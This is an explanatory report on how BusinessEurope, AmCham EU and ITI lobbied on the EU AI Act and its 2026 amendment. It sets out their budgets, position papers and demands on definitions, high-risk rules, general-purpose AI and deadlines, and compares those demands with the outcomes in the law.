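# BusinessEurope, AmCham EU and ITI on the EU AI Act

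## Who are the three groups, and who speaks for them on AI?

BusinessEurope, AmCham EU and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) are business associations that lobby the European Union. BusinessEurope represents national industry and employers' federations. AmCham EU represents American companies that operate in Europe. ITI, which has its headquarters in Washington and an office in Brussels, represents technology companies. All three lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, from April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, until June 2026, when the EU amended it.

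The three groups' views matter mainly because their members have to comply with the Act. Some members develop large AI models, some build AI into machines or medical devices, and a great many use software to sort job applications. The Act leaves much of the practical detail to technical standards, guidelines and codes. Work on those continued long after the EU adopted the law, so companies had a reason to keep lobbying.

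### The law they lobbied on

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, it defines four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check training data, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules. For example, people who use a chatbot must be told that they are talking to a machine. All other systems face few or no obligations.

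An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, or under Annex I, a list of EU product laws. BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) explains that AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which in the original text included machinery, toys and medical devices. They apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only through the product laws.

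The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks. Their providers must document the models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Following the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they comply.

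For high-risk systems, harmonised standards provide the equivalent help. These are European technical standards, and the law presumes that a company following one meets the requirement it covers. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, for example. The original timetable set 2 August 2025 for the GPAI obligations, 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, but the 2026 amendment changed that timetable.

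### BusinessEurope

Federations from the six founding member states set up BusinessEurope in 1958 under the name UNICE. It now has 42 member federations from 36 countries, some of them outside the EU, according to BusinessEurope's *What we do*. Unlike AmCham EU and ITI, it is also a recognised "social partner", so it can negotiate agreements on working conditions with the European Trade Union Confederation. Being a social partner also means that the Commission deals with BusinessEurope routinely, though it gave BusinessEurope no vote on the AI Act.

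BusinessEurope's top decision-making body is its general assembly, the Council of Presidents. An Executive Committee acts as the board, and a Committee of Permanent Delegates supports it. BusinessEurope compares the delegates to Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors that prepares ministers' meetings in the Council of the EU. Below these bodies are seven policy committees and about 60 working groups. The organisation has nearly 50 staff in Brussels.

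Organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending and staff in its Transparency Register. BusinessEurope declared spending of €6.0 million to €6.5 million and 31 full-time lobbyists for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*. LobbyFacts is an archive of register data run by two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. BusinessEurope's budget was still at about that level in May 2026, at €6 million or more, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The same publication lists around 600 high-level Commission meetings for BusinessEurope since 2014, more than for any other single lobby group.

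Markus J. Beyrer was BusinessEurope's Director General throughout the years of the AI Act. Pierre Gattaz was president when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Fredrik Persson succeeded him in 2022. A May 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Confederation of European Business* still lists Persson as president, but BusinessEurope's own profile now names Maciej Witucki.

BusinessEurope's Internal Market Department handles digital policy. The contacts for the group's July 2025 paper on digital rules were Martynas Barysas, the department's director, and Svetlana Stoilova, a senior adviser. The register lists European Parliament access passes for Barysas from February 2018 and for Stoilova from December 2021, but these dates don't show when either started their job.

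### AmCham EU

Companies join the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) directly. Its position paper *Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the association as speaking for "American companies committed to Europe" and puts US investment there at more than €4 trillion in 2023. The membership goes well beyond technology, and people from Boeing, ExxonMobil, Johnson & Johnson and Procter & Gamble have held posts in the association.

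AmCham EU is separate from the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington, which does its own lobbying in Brussels. Each has its own register entry, and in May 2026 LobbyControl listed €1.5 million a year for AmCham EU and €3 million for the US Chamber.

Either sum is small compared with what the largest American companies spend on their own lobbying. Meta declared more than €10 million and Amazon €9 million in the same data. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* counted 101 meetings between AmCham EU and members of the European Parliament after Donald Trump returned to office, against 458 for Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together. Big technology companies can get a hearing without AmCham EU, but the association can add the backing of manufacturers, drug companies and banks to a request that might otherwise look like Big Tech's alone.

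According to AmCham EU's *Board of Directors*, the board sets strategy and approves the use of resources, and three management groups handle policy, operations and communications. Employees of member companies hold many of the senior posts. The board's chair, Liam Benham, works for Boeing.

Malte Lohan became chief executive on 11 November 2024, six days after the US presidential election. Lohan came from Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, and succeeded Susan Danger, who had been with the organisation for 29 years, as AmCham EU (2024) announced at the time. The AI Act falls to the Digital Economy Committee, whose chairs all came from companies with a direct interest in the law:

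- Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM, whose re-election in May 2023 appears in AmCham EU's *Leadership Update* (2023). Leclerc later became a vice-chair of the board.
- Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft, whom members elected to replace Leclerc, apparently in 2025, according to an undated edition of AmCham EU's *Leadership update*.
- Marco Moragón of Workday, whom AmCham EU named as chair in a news item of 23 November 2026.

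Workday's place in that list deserves a remark. The company sells personnel software, and recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III.

### ITI

ITI dates from 1916 and is by far the smallest of the three in Brussels. It represents 80 technology companies, according to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile* of Marco Leto Barone, an ITI policy director. Its members range from internet platforms to hardware and software makers, and come from North America, Europe and Asia. ITI opened its Brussels office in October 2017.

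For the year to November 2023, ITI declared between €600,000 and €699,999, about a tenth of BusinessEurope's figure for roughly the same period. LobbyFacts' *ITI* shows 12 lobbyists, four working full time on EU affairs and eight spending a quarter of their time on them, which is equivalent to six full-time posts. For the same year, ITI listed a payment of between €25,000 and €49,999 to a consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs.

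Despite its small office, ITI had access to senior levels of the Commission. In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, ITI discussed AI with Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and, separately, with advisers to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. It met Vestager's advisers again in October 2022, with the AI Act on the agenda. On 24 January 2024, after negotiators had settled the main text, it met Jourová's advisers about AI.

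Jason Oxman became ITI's president and chief executive in 2019 and held a European Parliament pass in several later years. Guido Lobrano is the senior figure in Brussels, and internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile* lists him as Senior Vice President and Director General for Europe. Leto Barone leads the European team's work on AI. ITI has also advertised for a Senior AI Policy Manager in Brussels, requiring experience of the AI Act.

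Before joining ITI in 2017 to open its Brussels office, Lobrano ran digital and internal market policy at BusinessEurope and coordinated its Internal Market team, the area Barysas later directed. AmCham EU says its chair, Benham, also previously worked at BusinessEurope. Such moves are common in Brussels and are not evidence of a joint plan, but the people involved already knew each other.

### How far to trust the register

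The associations declared all these budgets themselves, and the figures cover different years. The register is not legally binding. LobbyControl, which wants stricter lobbying rules, suspects that trade associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU.

There is some evidence of bad data in the register, but not all of it involves hidden spending. In 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries, and the register's secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. The complaint led to changes worth €47.7 million across the register, of which only €2.45 million were additions. The rest came from entries that lobbyists had set too high or that disappeared from the register.

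The meeting counts have faults too. LobbyFacts warns that some meetings appear more than once in its data, and ITI's total of 61 includes four entries for what looks like a single meeting with Commissioner Phil Hogan in Ireland in March 2020. BusinessEurope's 600 may contain similar repeats. The figures show that BusinessEurope has several times the resources of either other group, but they are too rough for much finer comparisons.

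### Shared members

A large American company can take part in all three associations. It can join AmCham EU and ITI directly. It cannot become a full member of BusinessEurope, but a subsidiary in Ireland, for instance, can join the Irish federation Ibec, which is a member.

BusinessEurope has also given individual companies a more direct way to take part, through a partner scheme called the Corporate Advisory and Support Group. It has said that these companies "enjoy an important status" within the organisation. BusinessEurope's *ASGroup* (2020) lists 68 members as of November 2020, including Apple, Facebook and Google. BusinessEurope's *ASGroup* (2019), the list from October 2019, also includes IBM and Intel.

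Several of these names turn up again elsewhere:

- Apple and Google were ITI members when it set up its Brussels office, according to Benton's *DC tech trade association staffs up in Europe*.
- Amazon was an ITI member at the same time, and two Amazon employees held vice-chair posts in AmCham EU's *Leadership update* (2025).
- IBM, a BusinessEurope partner in 2019, supplied the chair of AmCham EU's Digital Economy Committee in 2023.
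- Facebook's parent company, Meta, had an employee on AmCham EU's Policy Group, according to another undated AmCham EU notice.

The lists come from different years, so they do not prove that any one company belonged to all three associations at the same time. But if BusinessEurope, AmCham EU and ITI all ask for the same change, that is weaker evidence of broad support than the same request from three unconnected groups, because some of the same companies may have argued for it in all three associations.

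BusinessEurope is the least exposed to this problem because its federations also answer to thousands of European firms that buy AI from the American companies and do not always want the same rules as their suppliers.

### From members' views to a position paper

Associations put their demands to the EU mostly through position papers, usually a few pages long with a list of recommendations. Staff do much of the writing. The first duty in ITI's job advertisement for a *Senior AI Policy Manager, Europe* is drafting positions and submissions, and the manager also supports an EU Policy Committee. AmCham EU has member-led committees for the same purpose, and BusinessEurope has working groups and policy committees. The finished text must be acceptable to competitors, and sometimes to suppliers and their customers.

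The paper rarely shows how hard that was. One exception is BusinessEurope's *The AI Act's Final Stretch*, a two-page statement dated 29 November 2023, when negotiations on the Act were close to the end. It warned the negotiators against rushing through rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The statement uses "we" throughout, as in "we strongly urge" and "we are alarmed", so a reader would take it for the united view of European business.

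But a first-page footnote to a sentence about how to regulate GPAI models reads "Confindustria has not found a common position among its members". Confindustria is the main Italian industry federation, so BusinessEurope was speaking without an agreed Italian view on a central question of the negotiation.

The footnote does not mean that Confindustria opposed the statement. It does not indicate which companies disagreed, how many there were or what they wanted instead. It also refers to all "the issues addressed in this paper", which include product liability and legal definitions, so the disagreement may not have been only about GPAI.

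Still, the disagreement is visible only because Confindustria failed to reach a position. A federation that settled a similar split by majority would have needed no footnote, and its minority would have gone unrecorded. Companies' views are filtered this way twice, first in the national federation and then in BusinessEurope. BusinessEurope's positions are therefore good evidence of what the federations were willing to endorse, but rather poor evidence of how many European companies agreed.

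## What did they want while the Act was being written?

When the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, all three groups supported its basic principle that rules should be stricter for riskier uses of AI. AmCham EU's first reaction, *EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), welcomed this "risk-based approach", and BusinessEurope did the same that October. Over the next three years, the groups presented most of their demands as a defence of that principle against the additions that the Council and Parliament kept making to the text.

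The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then met in "trilogues" to agree on a single text, and reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

AmCham EU left the most detailed record. It issued a first paper in July 2021, then a set of proposed amendments, and then *AI Act updated position* (2022), which goes through six disputed points in turn. BusinessEurope's papers are shorter. The evidence for ITI is thinner still, and consists mainly of an article by Guido Lobrano and three joint industry statements:

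- In early 2023 ITI and BusinessEurope were among 14 associations behind BIA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, addressed to Parliament.
- On 29 September 2023 ITI and AmCham EU were among 15 signatories of BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023).
- On 27 November 2023 ITI signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) with five other technology associations. Neither BusinessEurope nor AmCham EU did.

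These texts show what ITI was willing to sign, but not which points it cared about most.

### The definition of AI

The Act applies only to "AI systems", so the definition of that term determines which software it covers. The Commission's proposal covered software that used a technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", according to Portolano Cavallo's *The proposed EU regulation on AI*. The annex included machine learning, but also statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods. Read literally, the definition could cover a fairly ordinary forecasting model.

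BusinessEurope called the Commission's definition of AI too broad in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021). It preferred the definition from the High-Level Expert Group, a panel that had advised the Commission. That definition focused on systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy. Jeppesen, who worked for Workday and led AmCham EU's work on AI, complained in *Regulating artificial intelligence to promote innovation* (2022) that the proposal included tools "not normally associated with AI". By November 2022 AmCham EU wanted the OECD's definition, and warned that some members of Parliament were trying to make the Commission's version even broader.

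On behalf of consumer groups, BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) called for the law to have a broader scope, with basic principles and obligations. A person refused a loan is affected in much the same way whether the software used machine learning or older statistical methods.

The Council narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Just before ministers voted, BusinessEurope (2022) called the Council's text "highly positive" and urged governments to defend it against Parliament. Governments hardly needed to defend the definition, because Parliament adopted the OECD definition itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023).

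The final definition also follows the OECD's approach and separates AI from simpler software, as SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The groups got most of what they wanted in the definition, although it no longer has a closed list of techniques and still covers some logic-based systems.

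In the proposal, Annex I listed techniques and Annex II listed product laws. When the negotiators dropped the list of techniques, the list of product laws became Annex I, so the "Annex II" in BusinessEurope's 2021 paper is Annex I of the Act.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under the proposal, any AI system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however small its part in the final decision. A tool that spotted duplicate job applications could be in the same class as one that rejected applicants.

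ITI objected to this approach before the proposal was public. In *AI rules must help increase public trust*, Lobrano (2021) warned against "blanket classifications" that would extend obligations meant for exceptional cases to low-risk uses. BusinessEurope accepted that some Annex III uses needed special requirements, but wanted "objective and clear criteria" for choosing them. It also wanted the Act to regulate high-risk AI only where existing law left a demonstrated gap. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices already had to show that their products were safe, and BusinessEurope did not want them to face a second set of rules.

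AmCham EU proposed an actual test. A system would be high-risk only if it met two conditions:

1. It acts or decides autonomously, or significantly influences actions or decisions.
2. Those actions or decisions involve actual risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

AmCham EU argued that a broader class would discourage harmless uses and also weaken enforcement, because the authorities would have more systems to supervise.

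Under the Council's version, systems on the high-risk list would escape that label if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). BusinessEurope congratulated the Council on the compromise but disliked leaving the details to a later Commission act, because companies would have to invest before they knew the rules. It also complained that the high-risk categories still overlapped with product law.

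Negotiators agreed on the wording of the classification rules in October 2023, as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported. The result was Article 6(3). It exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

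- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the language of a document;
- detect departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing human judgement;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

The Article 6(3) exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants by profiling them therefore stays high-risk, so the exemption is less useful to a company like Workday.

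Under Article 6(3), as under AmCham EU's test, a system's classification depends partly on how much it influences a decision. But AmCham EU wanted a system to count as high-risk only if it met both conditions, whereas under the Act, a listed system is high-risk unless an exemption applies. In the 2024 text, a provider relying on the exemption also had to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

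The provider still makes the initial judgement and has an obvious interest in the outcome. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a critical chapter by legal scholars, argues that the law leaves key tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight.

The groups had less success with product law. AmCham EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a statement of priorities for the trilogues, again asked for a narrow definition of high-risk to avoid overlaps. The Act still kept its direct requirements for the products in Section A of Annex I. Manufacturers could combine the Act's testing and paperwork with what product law already required, but they had to meet both sets of requirements. The groups repeated this complaint in 2025.

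### General-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal had no rules for GPAI. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, circulated some that May, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Several members of Parliament tabled similar amendments. The emergence of models such as ChatGPT therefore only partly explains the Act's separate regime for GPAI models, although CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes the regime to it.

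In its statement on the Council text, BusinessEurope said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI (GPAI) "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It warned that Europe would be cut off from systems that use GPAI in high-risk areas, said that the effect on open-source software was unknown, and asked for an impact assessment. AmCham EU wanted the Council and Parliament to return to the Commission's original proposal.

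Both positions assumed that legal duties should depend on how a system is used. A company can use the same language model to write advertisements or to assess job applicants, and only the second use is listed in Annex III. The model's developer may not know how each customer uses it. AmCham EU therefore wanted the duties to fall on whoever decides a system's intended purpose. It argued that duties on the developer would apply "regardless of whether the AI in question poses a high risk or not" and would add cost without addressing actual risks.

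Supporters of model rules replied that some risks arise in the model itself. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) points out that one model can be the "building block" of hundreds of single-purpose systems. If the model picked up a bias from its training data, any of those systems may inherit it. A small company that rents access to the model can test its own product, but it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Some dangers don't depend on a downstream company, since a person can ask the model directly for help with a cyberattack.

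This reply seems right about defects that only the developer can find or fix. It does not show that every GPAI developer needs the same obligations, and a company that chooses a risky use still has substantial responsibility for it.

The two sides also disagreed about the economic effects of GPAI rules. BusinessEurope's 2022 statement gave no estimate of their cost. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) that the fate of AI in Europe would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation. BusinessEurope had a stronger case for requesting an impact assessment, because the Commission had prepared its own for a proposal without GPAI rules.

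By September 2023 Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) and on "foundation models", the large models on which other systems are built. AmCham EU and ITI were no longer simply asking for such rules to be removed. In the joint call, they and the other signatories wanted the law to focus on these models "if used for high-risk applications". They also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties did.

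The dispute sharpened in November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and backed codes of conduct instead, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Amnesty International's Agnès Callamard urged them not to give in to industry and called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy", ANSA (2023) reported.

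By then, negotiators were considering stricter rules for the most capable models. In their 27 November statement, ITI and its co-signatories objected that labels such as "highly capable" and "high impact" had no clear link to the risk of the systems companies would build. They also opposed new copyright requirements for training data, because EU copyright law already dealt with text and data mining.

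Two days later BusinessEurope complained that the GPAI proposals had "emerged abruptly" and with little consultation, though Italy's Confindustria had no agreed position. It called the new idea of "systemic risk" problematic. The draft already used "risk" and "serious risk" in several articles, and BusinessEurope feared that another category would cause legal confusion. It wanted the terms to match the EU's existing market surveillance law.

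In its November statement, BusinessEurope also wanted an obligation to give the next company in the chain the information it needed to comply. In theirs, ITI and the other technology associations wanted a formal mechanism for sharing information about a model's capabilities and limitations. By asking for this, they all accepted that a company building on a model depends on its developer, which does not fit easily with a purely use-based approach.

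GPAI was among the last topics the Council presidency prepared for the final trilogue, according to a Council of the EU note (2023). The deal kept the GPAI obligations, including the copyright duties and the stricter tier for systemic risk, according to Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*. The associations did get the information-sharing duty they wanted, in Article 53(1)(b), which Freshfields explains. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

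The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the definition a tautology and says it gives the Commission wide discretion. ITI and its co-signatories had a point here, because a comparison with other models or a count of operations is at best indirect evidence of how much harm a model could do.

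### Who checks a system, and who is responsible for it?

AmCham EU was already asking for self-assessment in September 2020, seven months before the Commission proposed the Act. Companies would check their own high-risk systems before selling them, and authorities would check them afterwards. The proposal took much the same approach for most Annex III systems, so on this point the groups were defending the original text. But EU product law had long let manufacturers assess many products themselves, and the Commission may simply have followed that model.

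BusinessEurope welcomed these internal checks in 2021. Jeppesen said that without them, providers of online software would have to wait for an outside body to approve their frequent updates. Some members of Parliament wanted outside assessment for every use in Annex III. AmCham EU responded in November 2022 that the assessment bodies would struggle with such a wide variety of systems.

Those members did not get what they wanted. The Act lets providers assess their own systems for all Annex III uses except some biometric systems, which an outside body must assess if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that product law already requires.

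The groups also wanted to change how the Act divided duties between the provider that develops a system and the "user", now called the deployer, that uses it. According to Jeppesen, the proposal treated AI like a physical product that a manufacturer hands over with instructions. Business customers often customise the software and control the data, so the provider may not see what happens next. AmCham EU wanted each duty to fall on the party able to perform it, and wanted the parties to be free to divide the duties by contract. BusinessEurope and ITI asked Parliament for the same freedom in early 2023.

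This demand suits software suppliers better than their customers, and BusinessEurope represents both. In its 2021 paper, BusinessEurope was vaguer than AmCham EU and asked only that duties go to "the actors that can ensure compliance".

The final Act puts most of the duties on providers. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. In that last case, the original provider must normally give the deployer information, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This is close to a request AmCham EU and ITI made in September 2023. Contracts can settle practical details, but they can't transfer a provider's legal duties to its customer.

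### What they won and lost

| Demand | Groups | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition close to the OECD's | All three | Accepted |
| High-risk label only for uses with real risk | All three | Partly accepted, in Article 6(3) |
| No overlap with product law | All three | Mostly rejected |
| Model duties only for high-risk uses | All three | Rejected |
| Information for companies that build on models | All three | Accepted |
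| No new copyright duties | AmCham EU, ITI | Rejected |
| Self-assessment for most Annex III uses | AmCham EU, BusinessEurope | Kept from the proposal |
| Division of duties by contract | All three | Mostly rejected |

The accepted demands do not prove that lobbying worked. Parliament and the Council both moved towards the OECD definition, and the US government had made its own requests in 2022. The Council had already proposed its compromise on high-risk systems when BusinessEurope praised it, although earlier lobbying could have helped shape it.

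The groups may still have had some effect despite their defeat on GPAI. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce its risks, while the final Act required this only for models with systemic risk. But France, Germany and Italy were also resisting Parliament's rules, and these large countries, unlike the associations, could vote in the Council.

None of the groups called for the law to be scrapped after the deal. AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) called it a "critical milestone" and turned to the technical drafting still to come. When Parliament approved the text in March 2024, ITI's Marco Leto Barone asked for "legal clarity and predictable application", according to IAPP's *Reactions to the newly passed EU AI Act*. Markus Beyrer of BusinessEurope welcomed the risk-based framework but worried about how much secondary legislation and guidance companies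 would need before they could tell what the law required of them.

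## What delays and changes did they seek from 2025, and what did they get?

By mid-2025 the Commission was preparing a "digital omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws. AmCham EU and BusinessEurope both published lists of changes they wanted it to include. Until 2024 the groups had argued mostly about what the AI Act should cover, but now they also wanted its high-risk rules to start later. A group of European chief executives made a similar appeal that July.

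### The July 2025 papers

Because the harmonised standards were late, AmCham EU proposed in a paper published on 3 July that the high-risk requirements apply only 12 months after the relevant standards came out. It set no final date, so any further delay to the standards would automatically have delayed those requirements too.

AmCham EU also asked for:

- A research exemption covering "all commercial purposes". The Act already exempted AI built solely for scientific research, and most development work before a system goes on the market. AmCham EU did not explain which commercial research still needed protection.
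- A leading role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. AmCham EU feared that other departments would write detailed rules without understanding the Act well enough.
- No new AI laws for particular sectors until the Act was fully in operation, and guidance for makers of medical devices on which of its duties were new to them.

The paper's examples of compliance costs come from laws other than the AI Act. One member company had more than 60 people working on the EU's rules for digital resilience in finance, and another expected audits under a cybersecurity directive to cost over €9 million. The paper gives no such figure for the AI Act, perhaps because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

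BusinessEurope's paper, which followed on 17 July, lists 29 problems with EU digital laws and proposes a remedy for each. On the AI Act, BusinessEurope wanted at least 24 more months for both Annex I and Annex III, and a "grace period" for the GPAI Code of Practice. It also objected to the fixed template that the Commission was due to issue for post-market monitoring, the checks a provider makes on a high-risk system after selling it. It wanted companies to design monitoring plans that suited their own organisation and technology.

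BusinessEurope argued for delay on the grounds that companies had too little time to prepare. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026, only six months before the rules applied. Energy companies might have just one month to work out which of their AI systems were high-risk, because governments had until July 2026 to decide which operators counted as critical. These scheduling problems are real, but BusinessEurope did not explain why solving them would take 24 months rather than, say, 12.

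### The dates compared

The date under AmCham EU's formula depends on when the standards appear, which has to be estimated. An industry *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, described the key standards as unlikely before December 2026. The table uses that month.

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
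| BusinessEurope: at least 24 months more | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| AmCham EU: standards plus 12 months | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Commission proposal: latest dates | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Amended Act | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, used a version of AmCham EU's idea. The rules would apply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, six months later for Annex III and 12 months later for Annex I, and no later than the dates in the table. If the Commission had confirmed readiness in December 2026, recruitment software would have had to comply by June 2027.

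Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and kept only the final dates. Companies got a delay of 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, well short of the 24 months BusinessEurope sought. Whether they did better than under AmCham EU's formula depends on when the standards appear. If the standards appear in December 2026, the Annex III date is the same as under the formula, and manufacturers of Annex I products get eight months more. If the standards appear in early 2028, the rules for Annex III systems will already apply without them. Manufacturers of Annex I products would have to comply without standards only if these were delayed beyond 2 August 2028.

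### From proposal to law

On 22 September 2025, before the Commission published the proposal, one of its directors, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament that a full pause was "not on the table", according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. Asked about a partial pause, he did not rule one out.

The day after the proposal came out, AmCham EU called the new high-risk timeline and the stronger AI Office "tangible improvements". It complained mainly about cybersecurity reporting, which a separate part of the package covered. BusinessEurope welcomed the "flexibility" on the AI Act and wanted the measures strengthened. It denied that the Commission had yielded to outside pressure. Consumer advocates were much less happy, and one quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) saw "deregulation almost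 to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

The old deadline of 2 August 2026 remained law until Parliament and the Council adopted the proposal. Companies therefore had to prepare for a deadline that might change, and negotiators had about eight months to settle everything else in the proposal.

Some associations wanted the deadline settled first. Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), writing for the German industry federation BDI, asked in February for a separate decision on the timeline. *AI omnibus* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, an association of digital companies, argued that a separate decision would remove "artificial time pressure" and allow a proper review of the Act.

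Forty-eight organisations took up the idea on 12 March in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They pointed out that the EU had recently postponed company sustainability reporting in this way, with Parliament approving the delay about five weeks after the Commission proposed it. They also wanted all products in Section A of Annex I moved to Section B, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products only through their own sector's laws.

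None of the three groups signed. BusinessEurope's absence is the most puzzling, because BDI, the main Finnish and Swedish employers' federations and the technology arm of its Irish member, Ibec, all did. BusinessEurope may have disagreed with the tactic, failed to agree a position in time or preferred to lobby alone. It had requested a delay itself eight months earlier, so its absence does not show that it opposed one.

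The separate postponement did not happen. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

AmCham EU, ITI and 13 other associations signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 10 April. BusinessEurope did not sign this one either. Most signatories represented software, internet or advertising companies, although the car manufacturers' association signed both this statement and the March letter.

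The April signatories welcomed fixed dates for high-risk systems. For AmCham EU this was a change, since its 2025 formula had tied the date to the standards. A fixed date is easier to plan around, but it does nothing for a company if the standards are late again. The signatories also supported Parliament's amendment moving Section A into Section B, and made two requests that mattered particularly to software companies:

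- **Labelling:** Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form that machines can read. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. The signatories wanted 12 months, for new systems too, and the same relief from the Article 50(4) duty to disclose deepfakes.
- **Registration:** The Commission had proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that providers treat as not high-risk under Article 6(3), and the signatories wanted Parliament and the Council to do the same.

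Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

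### What the amended Act gave them

The outcomes below come from the published law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Demand | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules 12 months after standards | AmCham EU (2025) | Rejected in favour of fixed dates |
| At least 24 more months | BusinessEurope | 16 months for Annex III, 12 for Annex I |
| Fixed dates | AmCham EU, ITI (2026) | Accepted |
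| Section A products moved to Section B | AmCham EU, ITI | Machinery only |
| 12 months' grace for labelling, including new systems | AmCham EU, ITI | Four months, existing systems only |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | AmCham EU, ITI | Rejected, but with a shorter form |
| No fixed monitoring template | BusinessEurope | Accepted |
| Grace period for the GPAI Code | BusinessEurope | Not granted |
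| Exemption for commercial research | AmCham EU | Not granted |
| Stronger AI Office | AmCham EU | Accepted, mainly for supervision |

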